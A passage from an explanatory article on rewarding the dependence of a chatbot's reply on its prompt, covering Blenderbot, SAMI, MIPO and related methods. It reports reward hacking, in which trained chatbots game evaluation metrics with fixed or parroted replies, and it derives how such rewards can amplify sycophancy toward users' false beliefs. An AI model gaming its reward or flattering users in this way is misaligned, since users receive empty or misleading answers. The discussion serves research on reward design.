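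In every combination, Blenderbot ended up with one of three strategies:

- **Fixed response (13 combinations).** It gave the same reply whatever the conversation, such as a line about being sorry to hear that, followed by a question about what happened.
- **Parrot (3).** It copied earlier lines, sometimes with small changes. After one speaker described suddenly doubling over and the other asked about recent exercise, it joined the two lines together and returned them as its reply, for a score of 0.9986 out of 1.
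- **Pattern (2).** It put copied words into a fixed template. One speaker said that a presentation had gone well and that being prepared had given them confidence. Blenderbot replied, "i don't think i gained confidence by being so prepared", and then said it was sorry to hear that.

The last reply uses the speaker's own words to contradict them, which shows that a reply can echo the speaker without agreeing. It scored 9.07 on a metric where human replies averaged 7.61.

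The researchers also scored replies that simply copied the conversation, without any training. The table compares their average scores with those of replies written by people. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Metric | DailyDialog: human | DailyDialog: copy | Empathetic Dialogues: human | Empathetic Dialogues: copy | PersonaChat: human | PersonaChat: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
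| USR retrieval | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.996 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| USR masked language model | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.885 | 0.267 | 0.794 |
| USR full | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.611 | 9.617 | 7.512 | 8.933 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.951 | 0.898 |
| Blender language model | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.358 | 0.153 | 0.223 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 |

Copying beat the human replies in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The USR retrieval metric is the closest of the six to PMI. A retrieval model learns to tell the real reply to a message from replies to other messages, and if it learned this perfectly from equal numbers of each, its log-odds would equal the PMI. The masked language model metric hides words in the reply and measures how well a model can fill them in, which is easy when the same words appear in the preceding message. The USR full metric combines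 these two metrics.

Only ATT consistently resisted copying. It comes from work on an adversarial Turing test, in which a model learns to tell human replies from machine-written ones. But a metric that resists copying can still be useless as a reward, and ATT had the worse problem of scoring nonsense far above human replies. On PersonaChat, Blenderbot produced a string of swear words and asterisks that scored 0.813, while human replies averaged 0.0024.

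The fixed responses are the opposite failure to parroting, because a reply that never changes doesn't depend on the prompt at all. The USR retrieval metric gave one of them, about loving music, a score of 0.9997 after a conversation about tea and museum tours. True PMI could not reward giving the same reply to every prompt. A reply that makes some prompts more likely must make others less likely, and the average PMI of a fixed reply over all prompts is never above zero. The fixed responses scored well because of errors in the metrics, so a more accurate measure of dependence would rule them out, but it wouldn't rule out parroted replies, which do depend on the prompt.

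Training didn't always teach a model to copy the prompt, even where copying would have scored higher. On DailyDialog with the masked language model metric, Blenderbot learned to give a fixed response that scored 0.505, although copying scored 0.811. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor exploration. In the run they plot, Blenderbot was assigning almost all the probability to a single next word early on, and by the end it was giving the same reply 94% of the time. Whether a model learns to copy thus depends partly on which responses it happens to try first.

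A metric's agreement with human judges did not prevent these strategies either. Crowdworkers rated 2,000 replies from people and ordinary chatbots, and USR retrieval and USR full tracked their ratings best overall, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61. Training on those two metrics produced all five of the parrot and pattern strategies. A metric can rank ordinary replies well and still give a high score to a reply that no ordinary chatbot would produce.

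### Isn't repetition normal?

People often repeat each other, so some echoing may only make a chatbot more natural. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) searched 187 recorded British conversations for sequences of at least three words that came up three or more times. The median conversation contained 149 occurrences of these sequences. They then used a language model to estimate how much information each word carried, meaning how hard it was to predict. Repeated phrases carried on average 68% less information than the words around them, compared with 42% less at first mention.

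They propose that speakers put familiar phrases around the parts that are harder to take in, which saves effort for both the speaker and the listener. They advise developers to prevent a chatbot from getting stuck in loops but not to suppress repetition that sounds natural.

This is a good argument against banning all repetition, but a weak defense of echoing. The repeated phrases averaged just over three words and never exceeded seven. About 91% of the occurrences contained no specific noun, and the paper's examples include "a lot of" and "I don't know", the reply that dependence rewards were meant to eliminate. The count also includes speakers who repeated themselves. People evidently reuse short phrases often, but that is very different from repeating someone's message back to them.

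Current models also seem to match the other speaker's style more than people do. Researchers call this matching linguistic convergence. To measure it, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) has a model continue a two-person conversation and compares the style of its reply with that of the latest turn. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured convergence in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The models converged on their users' style far more than people converge on each other's, both in small grammatical words and in words that carry content. The users converged on the models about as much as they would on another person. The fact that people also converge is therefore a weak defence of how much these models do. But matching someone's style is different from repeating their message, and these results don't show that a reward for dependence caused the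 convergence.

Repeating a whole message can be useful. A pilot reads an air traffic controller's instruction back almost word for word so the controller can check that the pilot heard it correctly. The baker with the dense sourdough, however, needs to know what to change. A simple test is to delete the repeated words and see whether the rest does what the user asked. "Your sourdough is dense and you suspect the kneading" fails this test, but would pass if followed by advice about letting the dough rise.

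PMI doesn't reflect that difference. Once a response has repeated the whole question, the prompt no longer helps predict the rest, because the response already contains the question. With the earlier numbers, a copy alone scores 85, and a copy followed by an answer scores about 85 whether the answer is good or bad. Under a KL penalty, the possible continuations after the copy keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. A chat model that normally answers after restating a question should therefore still answer, but restate the question more often. For today's models, this padding seems more likely than DialoGPT's complete collapse.

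In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) have a small model read a response and guess the instruction behind it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on this reward until it stopped improving, and its average score on five benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following rose from 62.3 to between 64.6 and 64.9. A model that only repeated its prompts would have failed those benchmarks, so rewarding a response for revealing its prompt doesn't have to produce such a model. But the benchmarks don't measure how often a response starts by restating the question.

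Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the instruction could inflate the reward, but say such responses are fairly rare and easy to detect, and that responses which begin by restating the instruction are often good. They add that their small model doesn't just return the repeated text as its guess at the instruction, and that the guess still depends on the rest of the response. This may be why the method is safer than DialoGPT's score. If a response consists only of a question, the most natural guess is an instruction to write a question, which shares fewer words with the original instruction. The researchers also planted paraphrased instructions in bad responses, and their method still picked the best response more often than models that graded responses directly and faced attacks of their own. That experiment tests whether a planted copy can make a bad response score well, but not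 whether training on the reward makes copies more common. They leave defences against such attacks to future work.

Nam and colleagues give an example of what milder echoing can look like. A user says that they like answers that are considerate about dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health-related matters. They then ask why a person in a short dialogue, who says they long for a salad, decides to join a colleague for lunch. The trained model answers under four headings, the first three being "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters", and suggests that the person "might have a cultural preference for salads". The paper presents this response as an improvement, and it does address the question.

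## How is dependence rewarded in large language models now, and what does it improve?

The answer about the salad came from a small Llama model trained with Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), which Nam and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. MIPO needs no human labels or answer key. The model writes its own training responses, and the method only has to record which prompt each one answers. Two years earlier, researchers at Stanford had used a similar idea for the narrower purpose of making a model follow written principles.

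### SAMI: following written principles

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, started from a guess. A language model fresh from its first training on raw text probably already has a weak link between a principle such as "be concise" and concise behaviour. Their algorithm, SAMI, strengthens that link. Another model writes some principles and their opposites, and SAMI combines these into short lists called constitutions. The model in training then answers each query x under several constitutions c₁, c₂ and so on, which gives responses y₁, y₂ and so on. Training maximises the average, over all j, of

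½ log [ π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yₖ|x, cⱼ) ] + ½ log [ π(yⱼ|x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yⱼ|x, cₖ) ]

The formula uses a grid of probabilities, with a row for each constitution and a column for each response. Each cell holds the probability of that response under that constitution, and the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The left half of the formula raises each diagonal cell relative to its row, and the right half raises it relative to its column. A response gets no credit for being likely under every constitution, so the objective is an estimate of the conditional mutual information I(Y; C|X), where C is a constitution rather than facts about the user. The experiments used only a two-by-two grid.

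After three rounds of this, GPT-4 judged that the trained Mistral-7B followed principles of helpfulness and harmlessness better than the original in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on risky ones. When asked how to pick a lock, the original model listed the tools, while the trained one recommended a locksmith. The trained model also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version (54% and 57%). A test on summaries used twenty principles, including "talk like a pirate". A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on fifteen of them got better at following the five it had never seen. On those five, it won 63% of comparisons with the original, or 67% when it reasoned about the principles first.

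Fränken and colleagues report several limits of SAMI. A model that trains for too long produces "gibberish". A KL penalty didn't help in early tests, so they stopped training early, and the final Mistral model is six updates away from the original. SAMI also tends to lengthen responses, so they corrected the dialogue win rates for length. It can only strengthen an existing link between a principle and behaviour.

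They also acknowledge that the method could teach a model to follow harmful principles. The objective does not favour good principles over bad ones. The constitutions included opposites, so training rewarded the model as much for being unhelpful under an unhelpful constitution as for being helpful under a helpful one.

### How random prompts turn DPO into a reward for PMI

SAMI needs an input split into a query and a constitution, whereas MIPO works on any prompt. For the baker's question, the chosen response y⁺ is the reference model's answer, and the rejected response y⁻ is the same model's answer to a different prompt, such as one about resetting a router. Ordinary DPO then trains on these pairs as if a person had labelled them.

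Nam and colleagues prove that this rewards PMI by way of InfoNCE, a standard method for estimating mutual information from contrasting examples. The argument is easier to follow as a guessing game. Suppose someone shuffles the two responses and calls them a and b. Either the model wrote a for this prompt and b for a random one, which has probability p(a|x) · p(b), or it was the other way round, which has probability p(b|x) · p(a). The odds that a belongs to the prompt are therefore

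[ p(a|x) · p(b) ] / [ p(b|x) · p(a) ]

Taking the logarithm gives

PMI(x, a) − PMI(x, b)

The best possible guesser needs to know only which response has the higher PMI, and by how much.

DPO trains the model on the same task. It scores each response by its hidden reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and treats the difference between the scores of a and b as the log-odds that a is the chosen response. The average loss is lowest when those log-odds are correct. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference in scores therefore matches the difference in PMI, so the hidden reward equals PMI(x, y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This PMI is computed under the reference model, which generated both responses, so it stays fixed throughout training.

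The ideal policy is then the one from the sourdough example, where the ratio p(y|x) / p(y) is raised to the power 1/β. Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. The advice about letting the dough rise had a ratio of 100, which becomes 10^20. At that setting the ideal policy would choose responses almost purely by PMI, so it would copy the prompt, because a copy has the highest PMI.

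Actual training stops far short of the ideal policy because the learning rate was tiny and most models were trained on the data only once. The loss also flattens quickly. If the true log-odds for a pair are 50, a model that estimates them at 5 already has a loss of about 0.007, which leaves almost no room for improvement. MIPO therefore strongly rewards making a response clearly belong to its prompt, but hardly rewards making the connection even more recognisable. This may be why none of the published examples looks like DialoGPT's copying.

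### Adding the user

For personalisation, the chosen response answers the request x with the user's context c in view. By the same argument, DPO then rewards log p(y|x, c) − log p(y|x), the conditional version of PMI. Nam and colleagues compare three sources of rejected responses:

- **Missing context:** the model answers the same request without knowing anything about the user.
- **Random context:** the model answers the same request for a different user.
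- **Reshuffling:** the rejected response is one that the model wrote for a different request and a different user.

Reshuffling takes the least computation because it reuses the chosen responses, but it performed worst. Averaged over the three personalisation datasets, random contexts beat it by 1.3 to 13%, depending on the model, and missing contexts beat it by 3 to 30%. This is probably because a reshuffled response is on an unrelated topic, so a model can tell an explanation of random variables from a description of an art studio without using the fact that the reader is in seventh grade.

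The rejected responses also have to be believable. Replacing them with random strings of letters and digits left one model no better than it was without training and made another worse. Increasing the number of rejected responses from one to ten improved three of the four models tested and hurt the other.

Missing and random contexts can give different baselines. In theory they estimate the same one, because the probability of a response to users in general is its average over particular users, but a language model's default answer without a user profile may differ from the average of its personalised answers. Using missing contexts therefore rewards any change that occurs when a profile is present, even if any profile would cause it, while using random contexts rewards only what fits this user better than another.

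### How much it improves personalisation

Nam and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of their three datasets come from real people. Community Alignment contains choices between responses by about 3,000 people in five countries, and PRISM contains conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Neither included the users' preferences in a usable form, so GPT-4o inferred them from which responses each person chose. It was told to avoid preferences about particular topics, so the preferences it inferred were mostly about style, such as a warm tone or vivid description. The third dataset, Multifaceted Bench, pairs instructions with invented preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.

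A larger model then scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it addressed the user's preference. A response won if it scored at least as high as a comparison response, which was the one the person had chosen or, on Multifaceted Bench, a personalised response from GPT-4o. The table averages the win rates over the three datasets. "Prompting" means the untrained model was given the user's preferences. The two on-policy columns are for a comparison described later.

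| Model | Prompting | MIPO | SAMI | Judge's score as reward | On-policy PMI | On-policy PMI and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3B | 79.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 34.5 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 62.9 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.3 |

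The paper's headline figures are relative gains over prompting of 3 to 16%, and 51% for Qwen 1.5B. In percentage points, the gains are 2.4 to 12.6, and 23.9 for Qwen 1.5B. Most of these gains are too large to be explained by chance, but they slightly overstate MIPO's advantage. MIPO has several versions that use different rejected responses, and each reported figure comes from the version that scored best for that model and dataset.

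The 7-billion-parameter result is weak. It comes from a single training run, whereas the smaller models had three. The improvement is only ten more wins across 478 test prompts (200, 194 and 84 in the three test sets), and only one of those ten was on PRISM.

Nam and colleagues did find gains with a much larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on Multifaceted Bench. Four commercial models compared its responses with those of the untrained model and preferred the MIPO-trained model's 54 to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the test again used 84 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. All four judges favoured MIPO, which is encouraging, but they judged the same responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would give.

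MIPO also made responses more varied on average. It lowered the average Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap in wording, for all five of the smaller models. The drop was largest for Qwen 1.5B, from 0.310 to 0.256, and negligible for Qwen 7B, from 0.310 to 0.309. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses raised the average every time. Most of MIPO's reduction came from Multifaceted Bench. On PRISM, overlap rose slightly for three of the five models.

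### Why would it help with arithmetic?

The more surprising results are on school-level maths problems and multiple-choice science questions, where there is no user to adapt to. The chosen response is the model's own attempt at the problem, right or wrong, and the rejected response is its attempt at a different problem. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the same responses | MIPO | Reward for correct answers |
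|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

The relative gain is 20% for Llama 1B and roughly 1 to 4% for the others. The fine-tuning column is a good control because it shows the effect of training on the same responses as MIPO without the contrast. This made every model worse, so the gains must come from the contrast.

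MIPO outperformed training on correct answers, but this is weaker evidence for MIPO than it seems. Rewarding correct answers lowered the scores of three of the five models, which suggests that the researchers set up that method poorly.

The contrast contains no information about which answers are right, so it isn't obvious why accuracy should improve. Nam and colleagues found that the trained models became more confident in their correct choices, and they suspect that the gains are smaller for models already trained heavily on similar problems. Accuracy may also improve because weak models often make mistakes by partly ignoring the question. A solution that uses the numbers in the problem has a higher PMI than one that strays from the problem, and it is also more likely to be correct. That would fit the large gain for the weakest model, although the paper doesn't test it. However, a careful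 solution with one arithmetic error depends on the problem just as much as a correct one.

### When the reward changes with the model

Nam and colleagues also tried the on-policy version that they expected to be easier to exploit, in which the model generates new responses as it trains and earns

log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

according to its own current probabilities. Their worry was reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to encourage. There are at least two ways it could happen. The model could lower π(y|x), the probability of the response when it knows nothing about the user, without changing how it treats the users it does know about. Or it could become more certain of whatever it already tends to say, which raises π(y|x, c).

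On Community Alignment, on-policy training took Qwen 1.5B from 63.5 with prompting alone down to 39.7, while MIPO took it up to 78.8. But that model is the exception. For the other four, the on-policy reward left the average win rate within two points of prompting, so for the most part it was useless rather than harmful. (The paper also prints identical on-policy results for Llama 3B and Qwen 3B on Community Alignment, down to the standard deviations, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

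Nam and colleagues attribute the poor results to reward hacking, but they show no response from an on-policy model, so readers can't check whether the hacking happened or what it looked like. Their results also fit other explanations. Qwen 1.5B did even worse when its only reward was a judge's score. The researchers attribute that to small models being unreliable judges, but the judge and PMI runs both used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001, nominally a hundred times weaker than MIPO's penalty. SAMI also uses probabilities from the model being trained, and it nearly matched MIPO on four of the five models, so a reward that changes during training isn't enough by itself to cause the failure. The missing experiment is PPO with PMI from the frozen model, which would separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

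At 7 billion parameters, on-policy PMI combined with a judge's score had the best results, at 76.3 against 71.4 for MIPO. This is probably partly because the judge used in training had almost the same instructions as the judge used in the test. Even so, adding PMI to the judge's score raised the average by three points, though only in a single run. Larger models may train better on this kind of reward, or the judge's score may keep the model from drifting.

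### What the judges could not see

The judges' instructions were to give 1 "if the response is general" and 5 if it "sufficiently addresses the user's preference". The instructions did not cover whether the response was true or whether the preference deserved to be followed, so a sycophantic response to a user who likes agreement would score highly. Suppose the baker's profile says, "I like advice that builds on my own ideas." Five tips for gentler kneading would deserve a 5, while a reply that questioned the kneading theory might well score lower.

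One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong even when the user gives no opinion to agree with. A user who enjoys characters' personalities and emotions asks about the same salad dialogue. The untrained model suggests that the speaker wants something healthy or more variety. The MIPO model suggests that the speaker "might be feeling a bit down or stressed" and is having a salad to lift their mood. This answer is closer to the user's tastes, but longing for a salad is little evidence that the speaker feels down or stressed.

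The judges' accuracy is another problem. Nam and colleagues report that the judges matched people's choices at least 92% of the time, but that figure counts ties as matches. When ties didn't count, the two main judges matched 63% to 78% of choices. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen gave nearly every Community Alignment response a 5, so it scored 100% with ties counted and 6% without. Language models also tend to prefer long answers, as the researchers concede. In all four of their printed examples, the MIPO response is longer than the default one, and unlike Fränken and colleagues, they didn't correct for length.

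The maths and science benchmarks avoid these problems because their questions have right answers, but they don't include users with opinions. None of the evaluations could have detected a rise or fall in sycophancy.

### The nearest test of sycophancy

Nobody seems to have tested a MIPO-trained model for sycophancy since. The closest experiment is on DPO more generally, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions they could answer correctly, objected to the answers in eleven ways, and counted how often the models gave in. The open model OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it, though its training data contained almost no conversations in which a user wrongly objects.

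The increase came mostly from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while swapping the labels so that the tiny model's responses were the chosen ones produced 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses had less than half the effect of DPO. DPO apparently passes on the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, even when no single pair shows that difference.

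In MIPO, the same model writes both responses, which ought to remove that difference. With missing contexts, though, the model sees a user profile only when it writes the chosen response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that placing a user's profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, and that even a conversation with a different persona raised it. The chosen responses might therefore be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, in which case training would reward sycophancy.

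If Blank and colleagues' result for two models also holds for one model under two prompts, MIPO with missing contexts should make models more sycophantic than MIPO with random contexts, where both responses come from a model that has seen a profile. The effect might be small in a model trained on these datasets, because most of the preferences in them concern style, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's choices in Community Alignment barely favour the more agreeable response. Researchers could test this with the code that Nam and colleagues have released.

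### Same name, different reward

Maximising mutual information does not always mean rewarding dependence on the prompt. In several other recent methods, the information is between the response and human preference. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, maximise I(Y; C|X), which has the same symbols as the objective of personalised MIPO, but their C is a label that records whether people preferred the response. The quantity therefore measures how closely responses go with approval, and they show that ordinary DPO on human preferences already maximises an estimate of it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, interpret reinforcement learning from human feedback in similar terms, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same pairing of response and preference.

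InfoPO's practical aim is to fix a flaw in DPO, which can widen the gap between two responses by making both of them less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Its loss is

−log π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)

The left-hand term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and the push against the rejected response fades as that response becomes rare. Xiao and colleagues report better results than DPO, especially on reasoning. The flaw could also matter for MIPO, because its rejected responses often answer a different question. They are therefore very unlikely to begin with, and making them even less likely would not change what a user sees.

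RMiPO does use the PMI of prompt and response, but only to adjust how hard each example pushes. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, start from pairs that people or other models have labelled. Training must separate the two responses by a margin γ, where

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, PMI(x, y⁺) − PMI(x, y⁻)))

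If the preferred response already has a much higher PMI than the other, the margin is small and the pair soon stops influencing training. If its PMI is equal or lower, the margin stays at its maximum. RMiPO therefore trains most strongly on pairs where people preferred the response that depends less on the prompt, which is nearly the reverse of rewarding dependence. Liao and colleagues report better benchmark results than earlier methods, using 15 to 20% fewer training resources.

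### Choosing what to tell the model about the user

A chatbot with a memory may have stored hundreds of facts about someone, and it has to decide which of them to put in the prompt. The usual rule picks the facts that most resemble the question. Fisher, Neville and Park (2026), in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, pick the ones that most reduce the model's uncertainty about its response:

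H(Y|x) − H(Y|x, m)

H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses, and m is a set of facts about the user. Averaged over users, the reduction in entropy is roughly the conditional mutual information between the facts and the response. If someone asks where to eat lunch, knowing that they live in Austin and like Tex-Mex narrows the answer considerably, while knowing that they are 26 and follow soccer does not. If no set of facts reduces the entropy enough, the method uses none, as it should for a trivia question.

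Computing the entropies for every question would be slow, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate the entropy-based choices. Its selections agreed with people's better than those of models 400 times its size, and it cut costs by up to 95%. The method favours the facts on which the response depends most, but it isn't strictly a reward because it doesn't train the chatbot.

Fisher and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, less uncertainty means more useful responses on average. In practice, they note, the model must give higher probability to the responses that people find more useful. This assumption is reasonable in the lunch example, but less so in the baker example if the chatbot has stored the note "thinks too much kneading is ruining the bread". That note could narrow the response from all the possible causes of dense sourdough to one, and the method would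 count the narrowing as a benefit even if kneading wasn't the cause.

*Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) describes a score that avoids this. It measures how far a memory shifts the model's belief towards the correct response, rather than in any direction. Selecting memories this way gave the best average accuracy across four benchmarks, though the advantage was smaller on PrefEval, where users often state their preferences directly and matching by similarity already works well. By this measure, the note about kneading is worth including only if it makes the right diagnosis more likely. Computing the score therefore requires someone to know the right diagnosis already.

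## Does the reward favour agreeing with the user over correcting them?

The objective that Nam and colleagues published for MIPO implies that, in a simple case, the reward should strengthen whichever tendency the reference model already has, whether that is agreeing with users or contradicting them.

### A worked example

Suppose many people ask a chatbot why their sourdough is dense. Half say they blame kneading by hand, and half say kneading can't be the cause. Suppose also that the kneading theory is false. The chatbot can affirm the theory, deny it or hedge.

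When the user believes the theory, the reference model affirms it 50% of the time, denies it 30% and hedges 20%. When the user rejects the theory, the model affirms it 10% of the time, denies it 70% and hedges 20%. Over both groups, then, it affirms the theory 30% of the time, denies it 50% and hedges 20%. Those averages are the baseline, so for a believer the PMI of each reply is

affirming: ln(0.5 / 0.3) = +0.51

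denying: ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51

hedging: ln(0.2 / 0.2) = 0

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each old probability by exp(PMI / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When the reward and the penalty have equal weight (β = 1), affirming gets 0.5 × 1.67 = 0.83, denying gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and hedging stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the model affirms the false theory to believers 69% of the time and corrects them 15% of the time.

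| Reply to a believer | Reference model | After training, β = 2 | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the theory | 50% | 60% | 69% | 82% |
| Denies the theory | 30% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| Hedges | 20% | 19% | 16% | 12% |

These are made-up percentages, and the result is a derivation from the published objective, not an experiment.

People who reject the theory get better answers after training. With β = 1, the model denies the theory to them 81% of the time, up from 70%, and affirms it 3% of the time, down from 10%. Across both groups, the share of correct replies hardly changes (50% before, 48% after), while the share that agree with the user rises from 60% to 75%. A benchmark that reported only average accuracy over a balanced set of users would show almost none of these changes.

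Training on this reward with β = 1 in effect counts the user's opinion twice. Without information about the user's opinion, the model's odds of affirming the claim rather than denying it are 30 to 50, or 0.6. If the user believes the claim, that opinion multiplies the odds by 2.8, to 1.7, and training multiplies them by 2.8 again, to 4.6. In general, the opinion counts 1 + 1/β times, which would be eleven times at MIPO's setting of β = 0.1, although real training stops far short of the ideal policy.

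Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as giving a user's claim too much weight. By that definition, even a reference model that gave every opinion the right weight would become sycophantic after training. But a model that had been giving too little weight to users' evidence, such as the detail about half an hour in a stand mixer, could improve.

### When the pressure disappears or reverses

If the reference model affirms the false theory equally often whatever users say about kneading, every PMI is zero and training changes nothing, whether the rate is 30% or 90%. The reward depends on how the model's answers vary with what users say, so it has no effect on an error that the model makes equally often with all of them.

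Now suppose the reference model often contradicts the user. It denies the theory to 70% of believers and affirms it to 50% of the people who reject it. After training with β = 1, it corrects 81% of believers, but it also wrongly affirms the theory to 69% of the people who reject it.

The reward can increase agreement even in a model that usually corrects users. Suppose the model corrects 80% of believers, affirms the theory to 10% of them, and hedges with the other 10%. With everyone else, it affirms the theory 2% of the time and hedges 10% of the time. Its affirmations are rare but go mostly to believers. Training with β = 1 raises the share of believers it affirms from 10% to 16% and lowers the share it corrects from 80% to 74%. So a model can pass most tests of sycophancy and still have a slight lean towards agreement that the reward would amplify. Many models probably have this lean,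 since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rises when a user's profile comes before the question.

So far the example has treated every denial as the same reply, but the wording of a reply often reveals what the user said. "It isn't the kneading" could go to anyone, while "I know you suspect the kneading, but that's unlikely" makes sense only as a reply to a believer. The wording affects the reward because, by Bayes' rule, a reply scores higher the better someone who sees only the reply can guess the user's opinion. With the original numbers, 83% of the people who receive an affirmation are believers, compared with 30% of those who receive a denial.

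If every affirmation and denial mentioned the user's opinion, each would identify a believer with certainty and have a PMI of ln 2, or 0.69. Training with β = 1 would then raise affirmations to believers from 50% to 56% and corrections from 30% to 33%. Hedging would fall from 20% to 11%, and the ratio of agreement to correction would stay the same.

The reward therefore favours agreement only to the extent that agreeing replies reveal the user's opinion better than correcting replies do. It pushes a model towards agreement more strongly if the model corrects people by stating only the facts than if it first acknowledges what they think. Real models presumably correct people in both ways, so the original example may overstate the effect.

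### Topic and opinion

Whether training picks up the difference between agreeing and correcting also depends on the rejected responses. Suppose one message in a thousand is about dense sourdough. If MIPO pairs a reply to one of these messages with a rejected response from a random prompt, the rejected response will be about something else 999 times in 1,000. Topic alone then distinguishes the two responses, whatever the chosen one says about kneading. If half the sourdough messages come from people who believe the kneading theory, only one of these pairs in 2,000 contrasts a reply to a believer with a reply to someone who rejects it.

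In theory this shouldn't matter. Measured against all prompts, affirming the theory to a believer has a PMI of 7.4 and denying it has a PMI of 6.4. Both replies gain ln 1,000 for being about sourdough, so the gap between them is still 1.02. In practice, DPO makes its largest updates on pairs the model still gets wrong, and a model that has learned to match topics gets nearly all the random-prompt pairs right. Random prompts should therefore mostly teach the model to match topics and have little effect on which opinions it expresses.

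Random user contexts remove that shortcut. Both responses now answer the same question about bread, so the model can tell them apart only by using the information about the user. In half the pairs, one user believes the theory and the other rejects it. Missing contexts also keep the question the same. Both methods therefore isolate the user's part of the input, which helps with personalisation, but that part is also where people state their opinions.

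MIPO's user profiles were mostly about style, but training on them may still cause sycophancy, because the data behind the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to DPO also looked harmless. They searched roughly 260,000 training pairs and found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected responses both did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to sycophancy made little difference. They concluded that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

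They explain the result with a ratio much like PMI. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected response, DPO's implicit reward approximates the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. MIPO's reward is the same kind of ratio, except that both probabilities come from one model given two different inputs. Blank and colleagues also tried six other objectives that contrast good responses with bad ones, and each raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

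### Why flattery can score low when agreement scores high

One recent result seems to contradict the worked example. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a response reveals its prompt, and found that sycophantic rewrites of good answers scored lower on this measure than the originals. Their method, CARP, uses the measure to train better reward models.

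The experiment starts with 20,000 prompts and four responses to each. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a language model's internal state as a short list of active features, produces 192 features for each response. A linear decoder then uses these features to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The response's score is the squared error of that prediction, so a low score means the prompt is easy to recover. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting the squared error amounts to adding a multiple of log p(x|y), the part of the backward form of PMI that depends on the response.

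The researchers then froze the decoder and trained a reward model on human preferences by minimising

−log σ( (r⁺ − r⁻) + k · (s⁺ − s⁻) )

where r⁺ and s⁺ are the reward and the error of the preferred response, r⁻ and s⁻ are those of the other response, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. The resulting model gives each response its usual reward minus k times its error. Training pushes harder on pairs in which the preferred response also reveals the prompt better, which is the opposite of what RMiPO does.

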